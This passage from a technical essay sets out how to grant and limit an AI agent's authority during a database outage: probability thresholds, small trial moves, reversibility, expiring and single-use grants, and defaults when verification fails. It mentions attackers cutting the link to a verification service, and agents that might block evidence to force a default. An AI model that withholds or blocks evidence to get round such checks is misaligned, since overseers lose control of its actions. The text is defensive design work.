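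These figures assume that R's errors and the checksum's errors are independent once we know whether the replica is intact. If the two tend to make the same errors, the check can be worthless. Switching after a match loses money on average if more than about 27% of the damaged replicas that R wrongly called intact also pass the checksum.

The gap after 02:00 could cause this. If half of all damaged replicas lack only the last fourteen minutes of payments, as in the earlier case, about 51% of damaged replicas match. R's statement and a match then give a probability of 0.915, which is below the threshold.

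But the checksum match also shows that any damage is probably limited to fourteen minutes of payments. If losing only those payments would be a loss of 20 units instead of 100, the average loss from a damaged replica that still matches is about 22. The threshold falls to 0.81, and the engineer can switch. The checksum is useful mainly as evidence that the possible loss is limited.

When a switch requires two independent checks to pass, their order affects only how long the decision takes, not its outcome. Böttcher and Felder's formulas favor starting with the test that is quicker and more likely to end the testing. Since a single failure ends the testing here, the engineer should start with a quick check that often fails.

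### Limits on what the agent may do

The engineer can refuse R's request, give R full control, or make a grant that is narrower, shorter or easier to undo.

Suppose R first moves 10% of customers to the replica. If the gain and the loss both shrink to a tenth, the threshold remains 0.952. A small trial alone therefore does not justify acting on weaker evidence, but it limits the worst loss to 10 units and may expose a problem before the other customers move.

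Limits on scope also have to hold when several requests arrive at once. In another example from Blackburn and colleagues, the purchasing agent has $5,000 left for the month and submits two payments of $4,000 at the same time. If the system only checked each payment against the remaining balance, both would pass. Instead, it reserves the money for one payment before approving it, so the other fails.

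**Reversibility.** Making mistakes easier to undo reduces *L* without reducing *G*, so it lowers the threshold. If the company keeps a separate record of every payment that the replica takes, the loss from switching back might be 20 units instead of 100. The threshold is then 0.80, and R's assertion alone is enough to meet it. Waiting for the checksum would still be worthwhile if the loss from the delay were no more than about 3 units.

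Evidence weakens as the system changes, so a grant of authority based on it should expire. Suppose the incident has a 0.5% chance of damaging an intact replica each minute. After a match, the probability that the replica is intact falls from 0.991 to the threshold of 0.952 in about eight minutes. A grant based on a 02:16 reading should therefore expire around 02:24. The 02:40 limit suggested earlier would be too late unless R had to repeat the check.

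Evidence can also stop applying without getting old. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests under normal market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer show that the agent can trade safely. Shajari's system then reduces what the agent may do, for example by requiring human approval for each trade. It can restore the agent's authority when the evidence improves, up to a limit the agent's owner has set.

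Shajari describes a second check, using the example of an approved order waiting in a queue. While the order waits, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. Nobody has edited the policy, so a system that looks only for policy changes could let the order through. Shajari's system numbers each state of the agent's authority. The order carries number 41 but the current number is 42, so the program that submits orders rejects it. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

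Li and colleagues changed permissions while real agent software was running. In 24 runs, a check at the moment of publication blocked all 12 actions whose permissions had changed and allowed all 12 whose permissions had not. EvidenceNet's gate is stricter because any successful configuration change makes all earlier observations stale.

R's grant should also work only once. If R orders the switch and receives no reply, the switch may still have happened, so R should check before trying again. In simulated tests by Li and colleagues, removing the rule that each approval could be used only once led to 12 unsafe repeats in 120 cases.

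### When evidence is missing

If the checking tool does not respond, the company can either refuse or act by default. Refusing is clearly safer, because before any evidence arrives the replica has a 70% chance of being intact, far below the threshold of 95.2%.

It may not be safer for the hospital that has lost its medication records, where the gain from switching might be 50 units instead of 5. The threshold is then 100/150, or 0.67, so a 70% chance that the copy is intact is enough to act on. A long outage can also lower the threshold for the payments company. If repairing the primary will take four more hours, *G* might rise to 25. The threshold would then fall to 0.80, and R's word would be enough to meet it.

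Attackers can exploit a system that refuses to act when evidence is missing, and also one that acts anyway. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a system that stops every agent when it cannot reach the service that verifies them, so an attacker who cuts the connection can shut down the whole operation. If the system acted by default, an attacker could cut the same connection to get an unsafe action through. Refusing is usually the better default where agents can influence whether evidence arrives, because an agent then gains nothing by blocking it. *EHV* recommends backup routes to the verification service, which reduce the risk under either default.

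Some actions should remain available when all others are refused. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, refuses ordinary commands if a signature is invalid or the checking program fails. A separate policy may approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or asking a person for help. A company could likewise let any agent put a database into read-only mode without new evidence. However, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which also halts robots by default, warns that stopping can cause failures when time is critical.

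#### When the evidence system has failed too

An incident can disable the tools needed to gather evidence about it. In October 2021, Facebook's data centers lost their network connections. According to Facebook (2021), the outage also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages, and the backup network was down. Facebook sent engineers to the data centers, where the buildings' security slowed them down.

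A control system can itself cause the incident. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of a June 2025 outage in which a policy record with blank fields spread around the world within seconds, and the program that checked usage limits crashed repeatedly in every region. If every action needs approval from one such program, its failure also stops the agents that could repair it.

When a record is missing in these situations, the engineer needs to know whether a check failed, did not run or could not reach its source. The missing record is not a sign that an agent is hiding something. *AGM* (2026), a memory system for robots, treats a failed query as no answer rather than as a pass or a fail. It waits and tries again, up to a time limit.

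The company should decide in advance what happens when that limit expires. It could let the engineer use sources that do not depend on the failed system, such as a phone call to the card processor or a direct login to the replica. If those fail too, the engineer can compare the existing probability with the threshold, as in the hospital example. Two people could then approve the action and write down why, so others can review it after the incident.

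### When signed records conflict

Two genuine records may seem to conflict because they describe different things. The replica's match for 02:00 and the card processor's 31 extra payments can both be accurate if the replica lost those payments after 02:00. The missing payments are enough reason to refuse the switch, so the engineer should not weigh the two records equally.

Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a confirmed violation gives a negative result, even if other facts are still unknown. If no violation is confirmed but a required fact is missing, the system waits. It accepts only when neither problem exists. This rule is sensible for an action that is hard to undo, provided that "confirmed" means more than a single failed check.

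Sometimes two records do disagree about the same thing at the same moment. Suppose one check of the replica passes and a second, independent check fails, with the same error rates as before. The replica then has a 54% chance of being intact, so the engineer should not switch. A third independent check would give the engineer enough evidence to decide, raising the probability to 98% if it passes and lowering it to about 1% if it fails. Böttcher and Felder describe the same approach in medicine, where a majority rule calls for a third test only when the first two disagree.

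The third check has to come from a separate source, because repeating the check that passed could make the count two to one and still leave the probability at 54%.

The most recent record should not automatically take precedence either, because messages can arrive late or out of order, especially during an outage. Li and colleagues' system ignores a late message that a task is "running" if it already has a record that the task finished. If it receives one record that the task succeeded and another that it failed, it holds the action until someone resolves the conflict. When the researchers removed this rule, the system took six unsafe actions in 120 simulated cases and failed to complete 12 legitimate ones.
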